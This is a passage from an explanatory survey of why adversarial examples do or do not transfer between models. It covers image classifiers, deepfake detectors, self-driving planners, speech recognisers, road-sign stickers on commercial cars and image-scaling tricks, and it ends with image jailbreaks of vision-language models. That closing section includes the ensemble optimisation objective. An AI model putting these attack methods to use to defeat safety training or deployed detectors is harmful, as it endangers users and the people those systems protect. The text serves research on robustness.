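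The cosine between two models' gradients can be very small in large image classifiers. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) measured it for five ImageNet classifiers and found averages of 0.01 to 0.04. Two random directions in a space of 150,528 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so the gradients are more aligned than random directions. But according to the formula, a small perturbation would keep at most 4% of its effect on another model.

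Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that untargeted attacks transferred well. They took 100 photographs that all five classifiers labelled correctly and changed each one's pixel values by about 23 out of 255 (root mean square), which is plainly visible. A single step along one model's gradient reduced the other models' accuracy to 7–25%, whereas random noise of about the same size left all five models at 67–86%.

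The formula fails here because it describes the loss only near the original image. Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that each model gives to images in a plane through one photograph, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient. The region with the correct label had a similar shape and size in all the models, and it was narrower along the gradient than along a random direction. It was narrow even in the opposite direction, where a small step makes VGG-16 more confident in the correct label. A long enough step along this line leaves the region in every model, although the models' gradients at the photograph are hardly aligned. Tramèr and colleagues likewise found that the decision boundaries of different models lie close together.

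So a small cosine severely hinders an attack that must remain invisible, but hinders an untargeted attack with a large budget much less.

### Why more optimisation can reduce transfer

In experiments by Kurakin and colleagues, the single-step attack that transferred best also fooled the surrogate least often. They suggested that the stronger an attack is on the model it was made on, the less well it may transfer. The linear example shows one way this can happen, because the best attack on the surrogate uses every value, including those that work against the attacker on the target.

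In a deep network, an attack that takes repeated steps can also end on a small peak in the surrogate's loss that other models don't have, because each new gradient reflects the bends of that loss at the current point. One remedy is momentum, which carries part of the previous steps' direction into each new step, so that small bumps affect the path less. *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* (Miller and Vosoughi, 2020) attacked a ResNet-18 through a separately trained surrogate of the same design. Ordinary small steps left the target with 22.4% accuracy, and small steps with momentum left it with 15.6%. With a surrogate from an earlier stage of training, accuracy was 2.20% without momentum and 2.23% with it. Momentum no longer helped, which suggests that the earlier surrogate had fewer such peaks to avoid.

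An image that lies farther past the surrogate's decision boundary usually transfers better, so fooling the surrogate more strongly does not always make an attack transfer worse. Demontis and colleagues therefore used the whole perturbation budget to make the surrogate as confident as possible in its mistake.

Attacks that minimize the change to an image transfer very badly. When Liu and colleagues reduced the root-mean-square change to between 1.2 and 1.6 steps, their attack still fooled the surrogate on every image, but the other models kept 84% to 100% accuracy. In the map for VGG-16, they found a small hole inside the region with the correct label, where an image fools VGG-16 but none of the other models.

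Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) found an even more extreme case in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*. They attacked networks trained for 100 passes through the data, using two methods that look for minimal changes, DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The altered inputs did not transfer even to the same network saved after 80 passes.

### Why a chosen label rarely carries over

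Liu and colleagues also ran targeted attacks on the same 100 photographs, using hand-picked target labels far in meaning from the correct ones. The attacked model gave the target label every time, but each of the other models gave it for 0% to 4% of the images. Raising the size of the change from 23 to 31 steps hardly helped, with rates between 0% and 5%.

For a targeted attack to transfer, the chosen label has to score higher than all the others in both models, so many more boundaries have to lie in similar places. The maps by Liu and colleagues suggest that they often don't. The correct label's region ended in similar places across the models, but farther out the models gave different wrong labels, even among three networks from the ResNet family. Each map also contained at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, which helps explain why a single gradient step towards a chosen label almost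 never produced that label, even on the attacked model.

The same gap appeared on Clarifai, a commercial service, when Liu and colleagues sent it 100 targeted images computed on VGG-16. They judged that 57% of the images received labels irrelevant to the original picture, but only 2% received labels close to the target. For images computed on four models at once, 18% received labels close to the target.

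Later targeted attacks from a single surrogate did much better. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested such attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255. Attacks from ordinary surrogates produced the chosen label on other networks 54% to 85% of the time, and attacks from better-trained surrogates did so at least 98% of the time. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, which makes the task much easier than it is with 1,000. Even so, untargeted attacks from the same ordinary surrogates transferred more often, succeeding 91% to 99% of the time.

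### Models that make different mistakes

A perturbation can fool two models into giving different wrong answers. Waseda and colleagues therefore divide the attacks that fool the surrogate into three groups: those the target labels correctly, those that cause the target to make the same mistake as the surrogate, and those that cause it to make a different mistake.

In one test, they ran a targeted attack on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a VGG-16 as the target. The attack changed the ResNet-18's label for 4,586 images, and the VGG-16 responded to those as follows:

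| Answer from the VGG-16 | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 3,910 | 85.3% |
| Same mistake | 426 | 9.3% |
| Different mistake | 250 | 5.5% |

When the researchers computed the attack on a DenseNet as well, the number of same mistakes rose to 842, but the number of images that failed to fool the ResNet-18 also rose, from 414 to 1,988. The linear example predicts this trade-off, since making the attack work better on the target meant giving up changes that worked only on the surrogate.

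Across three data sets with ten labels each, most attacks that transferred caused the same mistake in both models. Pairs of models with more transfer also shared more mistakes, with a correlation above 0.99. Liu and colleagues had found less agreement on ImageNet. When a single-step attack on VGG-16 fooled two models, they gave the same wrong label in only 13% to 43% of cases, depending on the pair. That is still far more than chance, since ImageNet has 1,000 labels.

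Even very similar networks often made different mistakes. Waseda and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same design and starting weights, so they differed only in random elements of training, such as the order of the images. On STL-10, a set of small photographs, a single-step targeted attack still led the two networks to different mistakes about 20% of the time. Larger perturbations led both networks to the same mistake more often, but did not make different mistakes less common.

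They propose that one perturbation can contain patterns for two labels, and that models weigh these patterns differently. To test this, they altered images so that two networks would each assign a different, randomly chosen label. This worked for more than 90% of images on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. They then repeated the mislabelled-training experiment with each of the two sets of wrong labels. When the images had been made to fool two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, new ResNet-18s trained on the two sets of labels reached 50.1% and 59.2% accuracy on ordinary images, against 10% by chance, so both sets of patterns were useful for classification.

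The result was weaker for another pair. When the labels were those meant for a VGG-16, a new VGG-16 reached 71.0%, but a new ResNet-18 reached only 10.2%. The ResNet-18 could learn almost nothing from patterns that were very informative to the VGG-16. Waseda and colleagues do not claim that such patterns explain every case in which models make different mistakes.

### Smoother and slightly robust surrogates

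An attacker can also choose how to train the surrogate. Adversarial training with a very small budget makes a classifier slightly robust, and attacks computed on it often transfer better than those computed on an ordinary classifier. The benefit disappears with a larger budget. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) reports a slight gain for untargeted attacks that peaks at a Euclidean training budget of about 1/16 and then declines.

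Zhang and colleagues explain the rise and fall by two opposing effects. The first is smoothness, which means that the gradient changes slowly as the image changes. They measure it by σ, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction around an image. If training has already brought the loss at an image to a minimum, the gradient there is zero, and the worst perturbation of length ε raises the loss by about

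$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma\,\varepsilon^2$$

Adversarial training penalises this rise and so reduces σ. It also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to those of ordinary models. At small training budgets, smoothness improves quickly and similarity falls only a little. At larger ones, the model is already smooth, but similarity keeps falling.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that similarity falls because adversarial training in effect uses different data from the target's training data. In support of this, they found that four common techniques that change the training images or labels all reduced similarity. One of these, CutMix, pastes part of one training image into another. They also tried methods that leave the data unchanged. One penalises sensitivity to small changes in the input. Another, sharpness-aware minimisation, looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if all the weights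 shift slightly.

The table shows how often attacks from ResNet surrogates fooled a VGG-16 at a budget of 8/255. ImageNette is a small subset of ImageNet with ten labels.

| How the surrogate was trained | CIFAR-10, any mistake | CIFAR-10, chosen label | ImageNette, any mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.4% | 32.7% | 28.7% |
| CutMix, stronger setting | 15.7% | 2.3% | 8.9% |
| Adversarial training, small budget | 82.7% | 52.4% | 52.1% |
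| Penalty on input sensitivity | 91.3% | 69.6% | 68.5% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 94.1% | 65.7% | 58.7% |
| Both of the last two methods | 96.6% | 77.6% | 76.6% |

Each column uses the same attack and surrogate architecture, so training alone raised the success rate on CIFAR-10 from 15.7% to 96.6%. A low transfer rate from one surrogate is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe.

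Slight robustness did not always help. Against a DenseNet-121 at a budget of 4/255, attacks made on the slightly robust surrogate succeeded 65.3% of the time, compared with 70.7% for those made on the ordinary one. The results qualify the advice of Demontis and colleagues to use simple, strongly regularised surrogates, because a surrogate can be very smooth and still point the attack in the wrong direction. They also conflict with the study of commercial vision services by Mao and colleagues, who found no strong link between transfer and either adversarial training or changes to the training data.

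### Why stopping early helps

Another way to get a better surrogate is to stop training it early. Miller and Vosoughi saved a ResNet-18 after every pass through CIFAR-10 and computed attacks on the saved versions, changing each pixel value by at most about 13 out of 255. Momentum attacks computed on the fully trained version reduced five other networks' accuracy to between 16% and 27%, while those computed on the best earlier version reduced it to between 2% and 6%.

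The best versions came from the 20th to 40th passes, whereas full training took 80 to 89. They worked well against targets at almost every stage of training, so the benefit doesn't come from matching the target's stage. Gains on ImageNet were usually smaller, and a MobileNetV2 surrogate gained almost nothing. Miller and Vosoughi attribute the improvement to a less curved loss with fewer local peaks.

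Several researchers have proposed that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones later, so that an early version relies more on slightly robust features. In *Going Further*, Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon tested this idea by training surrogates on data sets that Ilyas and colleagues had built to contain mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. If it were right, attacks from a surrogate that learned only from non-robust features should transfer better and better as training continued. Instead, attacks from both kinds of surrogate transferred best midway through training and then got worse. This counts against the idea, although it depends on how cleanly the data sets separate the two kinds of feature, and Ilyas and colleagues describe their method for some of them as an approximation.

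Gubri and colleagues found a closer link with the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each training step. Transfer peaked within five passes of the point where they cut the learning rate to a tenth. When they moved the cut to a later pass, the peak moved with it, and without a cut there was no peak. Sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights change, dropped at the same moment and then slowly increased again.

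They then reduced sharpness directly. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 4/255, attacks made on a fully trained ResNet-50 fooled nine target models 56.7% of the time on average. Stopping training early raised this to 70.5%, and training with sharpness-aware minimisation raised it to 79.7%. On ImageNet, using a ResNet-18, the corresponding averages were 13.2%, 14.5% and 18.8%.

This sharpness describes how the loss changes with the weights, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured how smoothly it changes with the image. They found that flattening the loss around the weights smooths it around images only slightly and unreliably. However, sharpness-aware minimisation did make the surrogate's gradients more similar to those of other models, so it may work mainly by increasing the cosine in the first-order formula.

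Neither account explains every result. On ImageNet, Gubri and colleagues compared attacks made on a surrogate trained for extreme flatness with attacks made on a slightly robust one. Each surrogate produced the more successful attacks against five of the ten target models. Against ViT, attacks made on the flat surrogate succeeded 4.0% of the time, compared with 17.4% for those made on the slightly robust one.

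### An attack with 27 numbers

If attacks fail to transfer because they fit the surrogate too closely, then an attack with very few adjustable numbers should transfer well. Warnecke and Rieck (2026) built one in *Almost for Free* from an image filter like those photo software uses to sharpen or blur. The filter changes each pixel by a weighted sum of its own value and its eight neighbours' values. It has nine weights for each of three colours, so the same 27 numbers define the attack on every image. An ordinary attack uses a separate set of 150,528 numbers for each image.

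Warnecke and Rieck adjusted a filter's weights on up to 3,000 photographs to raise the loss of one ImageNet classifier, then tested the filter on 5,000 others. The paper's summary gives success rates of 30% to 80% for filters of this size. To measure transfer, they compared filters fitted to other models with the one fitted to the target. At a root-mean-square change of about 25 steps out of 255, which is visible, filters from other models had 69% to 102% of the fitted filter's success rate. At about 8 steps, the range was 50% to 102%. The figures above 100% probably reflect small differences in strength between the filters.

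Warnecke and Rieck argue that a filter with so few weights has little room to encode the peculiarities of one model. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not isolate it, because the filter also has to work on thousands of images, which itself limits overfitting. The tests cover only untargeted attacks on three older networks. Having few weights also did not guarantee transfer. At the smaller change, the filter fitted to ResNet-50 lost about half of its relative effect on each of the other two models.

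Some of the effect may also come from general damage to the image. A fixed edge-detection filter did no better than random noise on two of the three networks. The fitted filters succeeded roughly twice as often as the fixed one on ResNet-50 and three times as often on Inception v3. When a fitted filter covering 25 pixels instead of nine fooled ResNet-50 at the smaller change, the network labeled the image "window screen" 39% of the time, perhaps because the filter adds a fine, mesh-like texture.

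## Which differences between models stop an attack

Two models built for the same task can differ in architecture, pretrained encoder, training data and random starting weights. They can also differ in how the surrounding software resizes or filters an input before the model receives it. Any of these differences can weaken an attack, but some matter much more than others, and which ones matter most depends on how the attacker computes the perturbation.

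### Architecture

The small filters in a convolutional network make its early layers respond to local texture. A transformer divides the image into patches and updates each one using information from all the others. State-space models such as Mamba process the patches in sequence and update a running summary. The loss gradient passes back through these operations to the pixels, so its pattern depends on them. A perturbation that disturbs one network's filters may have little effect on a network that combines the same pixels differently.

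Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, tested two models of each kind. The models compare two satellite images of the same place and mark where the land cover has changed, and from what to what. They altered both images in ten small gradient steps, changing no pixel value by more than 2 out of 255. Averaged over four data sets, the attacks cut the attacked model's score for finding and labelling changes by 88.11%, and the other models' scores by 4.43%.

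| Computed on | HRSCD4 | EGMSNet | BGSNet | CPGNet | ChangeMamba | FoBa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRSCD4 (convolutional) | 85.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| EGMSNet (convolutional) | 1.1 | 89.6 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
| BGSNet (transformer) | 0.6 | 1.9 | 89.2 | 12.8 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| CPGNet (transformer) | 0.9 | 3.4 | 26.6 | 89.6 | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| ChangeMamba (state-space) | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 89.7 | 10.3 |
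| FoBa (state-space) | 0.8 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.1 | 11.5 | 85.2 |

Attacks transferred between models of different kinds cut the scores by only 2.9% on average. Randomly shifting the images by up to one pixel, with no attack, cut them by 1.4% to 3.2%. Most of these transferred attacks therefore did about as much harm as a tiny shift of the image.

Attacks can fail to transfer even between models in the same broad family. Attacks on either of the two convolutional models, which have different encoders, barely affected the other. Attacks transferred best between BGSNet and CPGNet, which both use the PVTv2-B2 encoder, and the two state-space models use a smaller and a larger version of one design. Yu and colleagues present the link between similar encoders and transfer as an association, because the models also differ in other ways and the researchers did not compare their gradients. They also used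 an ordinary attack with a very small budget and no features meant to improve transfer, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

Architecture also matters when the change is visible and the attacker uses no gradients. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) covered about 2% of a photograph with thin coloured bars and used a query attack to find positions that fooled a classifier. These images transferred moderately well between related convolutional networks and less well between convolutional networks and transformers.

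### Pretraining and training data

Developers often take an encoder trained on a large collection of images and train it further for a new task. If the later training leaves many of the encoder's sensitivities in place, two models built from the same encoder can share weaknesses that came from it, even if their tasks differ.

The satellite models differ in too many ways to isolate this effect. To isolate it, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors to tell real faces from manipulated ones. They used every combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (ImageNet or face recognition) and five training sets. Four of the training sets each contained one type of manipulation, such as face swapping, and the fifth contained all four.

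The researchers then altered 2,000 manipulated images, using a perturbation budget of 8, so that each detector would accept them as real. For each of two attacks, this gave 3,540 combinations of a surrogate and a different target. To measure the effect of one shared property, they compared pairs of detectors that matched in the other properties. The table shows how many percentage points each shared property added to the success rate.

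| Shared by surrogate and target | AutoAttack | Attack with random transformations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 | 13.5 |
| Pretraining | 9.4 | 21.3 |
| Training data | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Broad family only | 3.7 | 7.1 |

AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks for testing robustness. A second attack rotates, shifts and rescales the image and adds noise to it while computing the perturbation, and aims to fool the surrogate, the model used to compute the perturbation, by a clear margin. Both attacks fooled their surrogates more than 99% of the time on average, but on other detectors AutoAttack succeeded 7.21% of the time and the second attack 19.52%.

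A perturbation that has to survive rotation and noise can't rely as much on one network's exact response to individual pixels. Mamede and colleagues therefore suggest that the second attack exploits patterns that detectors learned from the same data, while AutoAttack depends more on how a particular architecture responds to inputs close to the original image. They did not check this by measuring gradients or representations. But most of the pretraining comparisons involve two different architectures, which can't have the same weights, so the pretraining data seems to make quite different networks sensitive to similar perturbations, as the shared-feature argument predicts.

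Overlap in the training data did not always help attacks transfer. With the second attack, transfer between detectors trained on all four types of manipulation and those trained on only one was 24% to 34% for three of the types, but 13% to 14% for face editing. The researchers trained each detector only once, so they could not tell how much the results would vary with another random seed.

The averages are low, but results differ widely between surrogates. In a further test, the researchers excluded every surrogate that shared the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. For 64.48% of images on average, at least one of the remaining perturbations still fooled the target. An attacker would need feedback from the target to know which one to use, so this figure is an upper bound for that collection of attacks rather than a typical success rate.

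### When a shared encoder is not enough

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners for self-driving cars. Each planner uses camera images to score a fixed set of possible paths, then picks the highest-scoring one. Three belong to the GTRS family and have the same encoder design and image processing. The fourth, DiffusionDrive, has a different encoder and works at a lower resolution.

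To test transfer, the researchers computed one universal perturbation on each planner and added it to every frame from one camera. They measured the effect with a driving score from 0 to 1, which falls when the planned path leads to a collision, leaves the road or makes too little progress. They report almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, but give no figures.

Attacks transferred only partially within the GTRS family. The perturbation computed on GTRS-DP cut that planner's score from 0.87 to 0.09, but it lowered GTRS-Dense's score only from 0.86 to 0.78 and GTRS-Aug's from 0.84 to 0.80. GTRS-Aug also scored 0.81 against the perturbation from GTRS-Dense. GTRS-Aug was trained on altered images to make it more robust, which may explain why it resisted transferred attacks despite having the same encoder design. That training gave little protection against a direct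 attack, which cut its score to 0.49.

Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the attacks' failure to transfer across families to differences in encoder, resolution and how the planners choose a path. DiffusionDrive and GTRS differ in all three, so the experiment can't show which matters most.

### Why transfer is asymmetric

In the satellite experiment, attacks computed on CPGNet cut BGSNet's score by 26.59%, but attacks in the other direction cut CPGNet's score by only 12.76%. The angle between the two models' gradients is the same in both directions, so it can't cause this gap. In the first-order formula for small perturbations, only the length of the target's gradient differs. Suppose that length is 10 for model A and 4 for model B, the cosine is 0.2 and ε is 1. An attack from A raises B's loss by 4 × 0.2 = 0.8, while an attack from B raises A's loss by 10 × 0.2 = 2, so A, the more sensitive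 model, is easier to attack. The distance to the decision boundary also matters, since the same rise in loss may change one model's answer but not the other's.

With larger perturbations, the quality of the surrogate also matters, and the driving planners may be an example. GTRS-DP was far more sensitive to a direct attack, losing 0.78 points to its own perturbation, compared with 0.29 for GTRS-Dense. Yet when each planner was given the other's perturbation, GTRS-Dense lost more, 0.086 points compared with 0.067 for GTRS-DP, which is the opposite of what sensitivity alone would predict.

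Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that GTRS-DP is the better surrogate because it refines a path over many steps, so an attack on it has to disrupt the encoder's output broadly. An attack on GTRS-Dense only has to change the scores of particular paths. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately, and the gap between the two models is small.

Some targets are easier to fool regardless of the surrogate. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) computed attacks on four convolutional networks using medical images. Transferred attacks succeeded 81% to 82% of the time on Inception-v3 and 72% to 74% on ResNet-50, whichever network served as the surrogate. These rates are hard to interpret because the researchers used networks trained on ImageNet without training them further on the medical images, so many of the errors may have had nothing to do with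 the attacks.

Asymmetry in transfer seems to depend on the individual models rather than their general type. Mamede and colleagues tested whether transformers were better surrogates for convolutional networks than the reverse, and made similar comparisons for pretraining and training data. They found no consistent advantage in either direction after correcting for the number of tests.

### Random seeds and speech recognition

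A random seed sets a network's starting weights and often the order of its training examples. Changing only the seed makes attacks transfer less often between image classifiers, as the two copies of Inception v3 showed, but many still succeed. In speech recognition, it can stop targeted attacks altogether. *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks* (2022) cites experiments in which targeted attacks failed to transfer between versions of DeepSpeech2 that differed only in their seed.

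Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues examined the parts of a speech recogniser in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) to find out why attacks on these systems often fail to transfer. A typical system cuts a recording into short overlapping frames and summarises the sound in each frame as a list of numbers. A neural network then assigns a character to every frame, producing something like "hheellllo", and the system merges the repeated characters into words.

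The researchers began with DeepSpeech, a full-sized system, but the transfer rate stayed at 0% whatever part they changed, so they built a much smaller recogniser. It had about 250,000 weights and recognised only the spoken numbers one to nine. They trained five copies with the same design, data and even random seed. The copies still differed slightly, agreeing on 92% of recordings. To succeed, an attack had to make both the surrogate and the target output the same wrong number.

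In this simple system, 42% of attacks transferred. The researchers then changed one part at a time and retrained all the copies.

| Change to the simple recogniser | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|
| None | 42% |
| Images of handwritten digits instead of sound | 19% |
| Learned sound features instead of hand-designed ones | 60% |
| Convolutional layer instead of a recurrent one | 88% |
| One label for the whole recording | 99% |
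| Larger vocabulary | 19% |
| More words in each recording | 4% |

Transfer fell when the researchers replaced the recordings with images, so sound itself is not the obstacle. The hand-designed features discard some fine detail in the sound, which may remove part of the perturbation. A recurrent layer passes information from each frame to the next, so a small difference between two models early in a recording can affect everything after it.

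The largest gain came from asking for a single label. When the system assigns a character to every frame, the perturbation has to work on nearly all of them. Suppose a recording has 50 frames and the attack carries over to each with a probability of 95%. If the frames were independent, the whole transcription would carry over only

$$0.95^{50} \approx 8\%$$

of the time. Real frames are not independent, and merging repeated characters hides some errors, but a few wrong frames can still turn "cat" into "hat". Longer recordings and larger vocabularies add more ways to go wrong. Real systems combine all these obstacles with far larger networks, which would explain why almost nothing transfers between them.

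*Watch What You Pretrain For* (2022) proposes that transfer falls as the target becomes more precise, even if the attack still works perfectly on the surrogate. A targeted attack on CIFAR-10 has to produce one of ten possible labels. With a vocabulary of 170,000 words, an attack that targets a five-word sequence has to produce one of about $10^{26}$ possible sequences.

*A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) argues that the failed attacks probably fitted DeepSpeech too closely, and that a robust perturbation may matter more for transfer than similarity between the models. Its main example is CommanderSong, an attack that added random noise while computing the perturbation. Its recordings transferred from Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, to a system from the Chinese company iFlytek. Similarly, the deepfake attack with random transformations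 transferred better.

Newer speech models are also less resistant to transferred attacks. Many begin with self-supervised pretraining, which uses recordings without transcripts, and *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* reports that targeted attacks transfer between such models. In *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization* (2025), an attack uses the low-level sound representations of pretrained speech models to guide the perturbation. It transferred significantly better to two commercial services and one leading open model than the same attack without this step. The near-zero transfer rates of 2022 therefore apply to the systems and attacks of that time, not to speech recognition in general.

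### Processing before the model

A model may not receive the exact pixel values that an attacker computed. Software usually resizes an image before passing it to the model, and shrinking it blends or discards neighbouring pixels. This can remove most of a perturbation made of fine detail. DiffusionDrive works with images of 256 by 1,024 pixels and the GTRS planners with images of 512 by 2,048, so the same altered camera frame reaches them with different amounts of detail. Bouzidi and colleagues consider this difference one reason their attacks did not transfer between the two families.

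Photographing an image changes it even more. Gupta and colleagues photographed their altered pictures with a phone held straight at a distance of 20 centimetres, then ran the photos through a ResNet-50. Their attack's success rate fell from 99% on the digital files to 46% on the photographs. A rival attack that uses irregular patches fell less, from 85% to 52%, and so did better on the photographs. The researchers describe the test as preliminary.

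An attacker can also exploit the resizing itself. In an image-scaling attack, a large picture looks ordinary, but a different picture appears when software shrinks it. Suppose a service reduces photographs from 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to 250 by 250. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, keeps one pixel from each block of 16. The attacker works out which pixels the software will keep and replaces only those with pixels from the hidden picture. The model then receives only the hidden picture, while people looking at the full-size image see mostly the 94% of pixels that the attacker left alone, perhaps with some faint specks.

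The attack depends on the exact method. Take a block in which the visible pixels have a value of 200 and the hidden pixel has a value of 40. Nearest-neighbour scaling gives 40. A method that averages the whole block gives

$$\frac{15 \times 200 + 40}{16} = 190$$

so the hidden picture almost disappears. Changing the output size also disrupts the attack. If the software shrinks the photograph to 200 by 200 instead, it keeps every fifth pixel in each direction rather than every fourth. Only one in 16 of the pixels it keeps then comes from the hidden picture. Other scaling methods combine a few pixels from each block, and an attacker can adjust the values to suit them, but a picture prepared for one method may show nothing under another.

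An attack on the resizing step doesn't depend on the model's weights. The same file can work against many unrelated models that share a resizing step, yet fail against a copy of one of them that uses a different step. Text offers an even broader common target because nearly all systems that read it use Unicode, so invisible characters reach any model whose software doesn't remove them. Their effect can still vary, because models split text into units differently. Speech systems also share processing steps, and *The Faults in our ASRs* (2020) notes that attacks on the signal processing can transfer where gradient-based ones usually fail.

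### Road signs and commercial cars

A commercial car combines several of these obstacles. The attacker does not know the sign-recognition model or its training data, and the car sees the printed sign through its own camera from changing distances. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) nevertheless reported that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial system on the road. Later tests on commercial cars also covered only one model each, so it remained unclear how general the danger was.

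Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from different leading brands with stickers meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed-limit signs. They computed the sticker patterns on public surrogate models. They first checked their versions of three published attacks against the original results on the same surrogates. Two had almost the same success rates as in the original papers, and the third had a higher one.

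Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, surrogate and car, 28 had no effect. The other two worked every time, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. The original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models.

Differences between the models explain only part of this gap. Wang and colleagues found that the cars commonly remember a sign once they have detected it, and keep it on the display until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To make a car see a sign that isn't there, it has to succeed only once. If there are $n$ such moments, each independent and with the same chance of success $p$, the two probabilities are

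$$P_{\text{hide}} = p^n \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If 20 moments are independent, an attack that hides a sign 90% of the time at each moment has only a 12% chance of hiding it throughout. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time at each moment has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Successive camera frames resemble one another, so the real difference is probably smaller.

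When Wang and colleagues took this memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of about 50% to 90% dropped to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the model. An attack that fails on a real car might therefore have failed even with the car's own weights, so poor transfer isn't always the cause. A low transfer rate between research models doesn't guarantee safety either. One of the attacks that worked every time on a commercial car had transferred less than 20% of the time in its original paper.

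## Attacks that steer what a language model says

A vision-language model takes an image and a written request and answers in free text, so an attacker can try to use the image to steer the whole answer rather than only change a label, as attacks on image classifiers do. Most of the research is on jailbreaks, inputs that make a model comply with requests its safety training should lead it to refuse. Two studies published in 2024 found almost no transfer of attack images between vision-language models. Transfer had seemed likely because attacks were known to transfer often between image classifiers, and computed strings of text had reportedly transferred from small open language models to commercial ones.

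### From pixels to an answer

Most open vision-language models have three parts. An encoder divides the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, so a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, becomes 256 lists. A connector, usually a small network, converts each list into the form the language model uses for words, which for Vicuna-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers. The language model then processes the image and the request as one sequence and produces its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time.

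Developers usually start with an existing encoder and language model. They then train the connector, and often the language model too, on images paired with text. Two vision-language models can therefore have the same encoder and original language model but different connectors.

An attacker who has the weights can pass the gradient back through all three parts to the pixels. To find one image $x$ that works for many requests, the attacker picks requests $q_n$ with desired answers $y_n$ and minimises

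$$L(x) = -\sum_{m}\sum_{n} \log p_m(y_n \mid x, q_n)$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that model $m$ gives to an answer. With several models in the outer sum, this is an ensemble attack. The image often doesn't have to look normal, because the person who sends it may be the attacker. Larger changes usually transfer better between classifiers, so this extra freedom ought to help.

### Success on every attacked model and failure on the rest

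Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models, including 18 they built themselves. The models combined several encoders with language models such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, rated how harmful and useful each answer was. The researchers compared these ratings with those for the unaltered starting image, so an answer the model would have given anyway did not count as an effect of the attack.

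The researchers first attacked 30 models one at a time. Every image worked on the model it was computed on, within about 500 gradient steps, whether or not the language model had received safety training. The images had little or no effect on any other model, regardless of whether the two models shared an encoder or a language model, which set of requests the researchers used, or whether the attack started from a photograph or random noise. Among deepfake detectors, by contrast, a shared architecture or pretraining clearly raised the transfer rate.

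Next, they computed one image on each of three ensembles of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its ensemble, even for requests that the researchers had not used to compute it, but failed on every model outside the ensemble. Attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one and reached the same loss. Running the computation for much longer did not make the images transfer either.

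Niu and colleagues had reported earlier in 2024 that such images do transfer between open models. Schaeffer and colleagues object that the earlier study counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, so even nonsense would have counted. The study also gave no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues sent the request from one of its examples to the same model without an image, the answer was almost identical.

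### Near-copies of the target

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions that should make transfer easier. They took four models that had started with the same encoder, language model and random connector weights. One was trained on a standard collection of images and text, and the others on that collection plus one or two more. An image computed on the first model raised the average harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The first model's own score was about 87.5%.

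Further training on the same data also weakened the attack. The researchers computed an image on a model that had made one pass through its training data, then tested it on later versions of that model. The effect was strongest after another quarter or half of a pass, then declined. After two more passes, the score was about 40%, not far above the roughly 30% without an attack.

An image computed on a model trained in one stage had no effect on its counterpart trained in two stages, although both had started from identical weights. In two-stage training, developers first train the connector while keeping the language model fixed, then train both together; one-stage training skips the first step. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the extra stage amounts to starting the joint training with a different connector. This suggests that how image information enters the language model matters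 a great deal for transfer, although the evidence is a single comparison.

Schaeffer and colleagues achieved strong transfer only by attacking several near-copies at once. From nine closely related models, they picked one as the target and computed images on one, two or all eight of the others. Transfer improved as they attacked more models, and with eight the score on the target came close to the maximum. The exception was the two-stage model, on which even the image computed on all eight others failed. An attacker rarely has eight near-copies of a commercial model, and the researchers could not define precisely how similar the models have to be.

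They suggest that an image may give the attacker too much freedom. A string of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 can take about $10^{104}$ forms. An image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values for each pixel, can take

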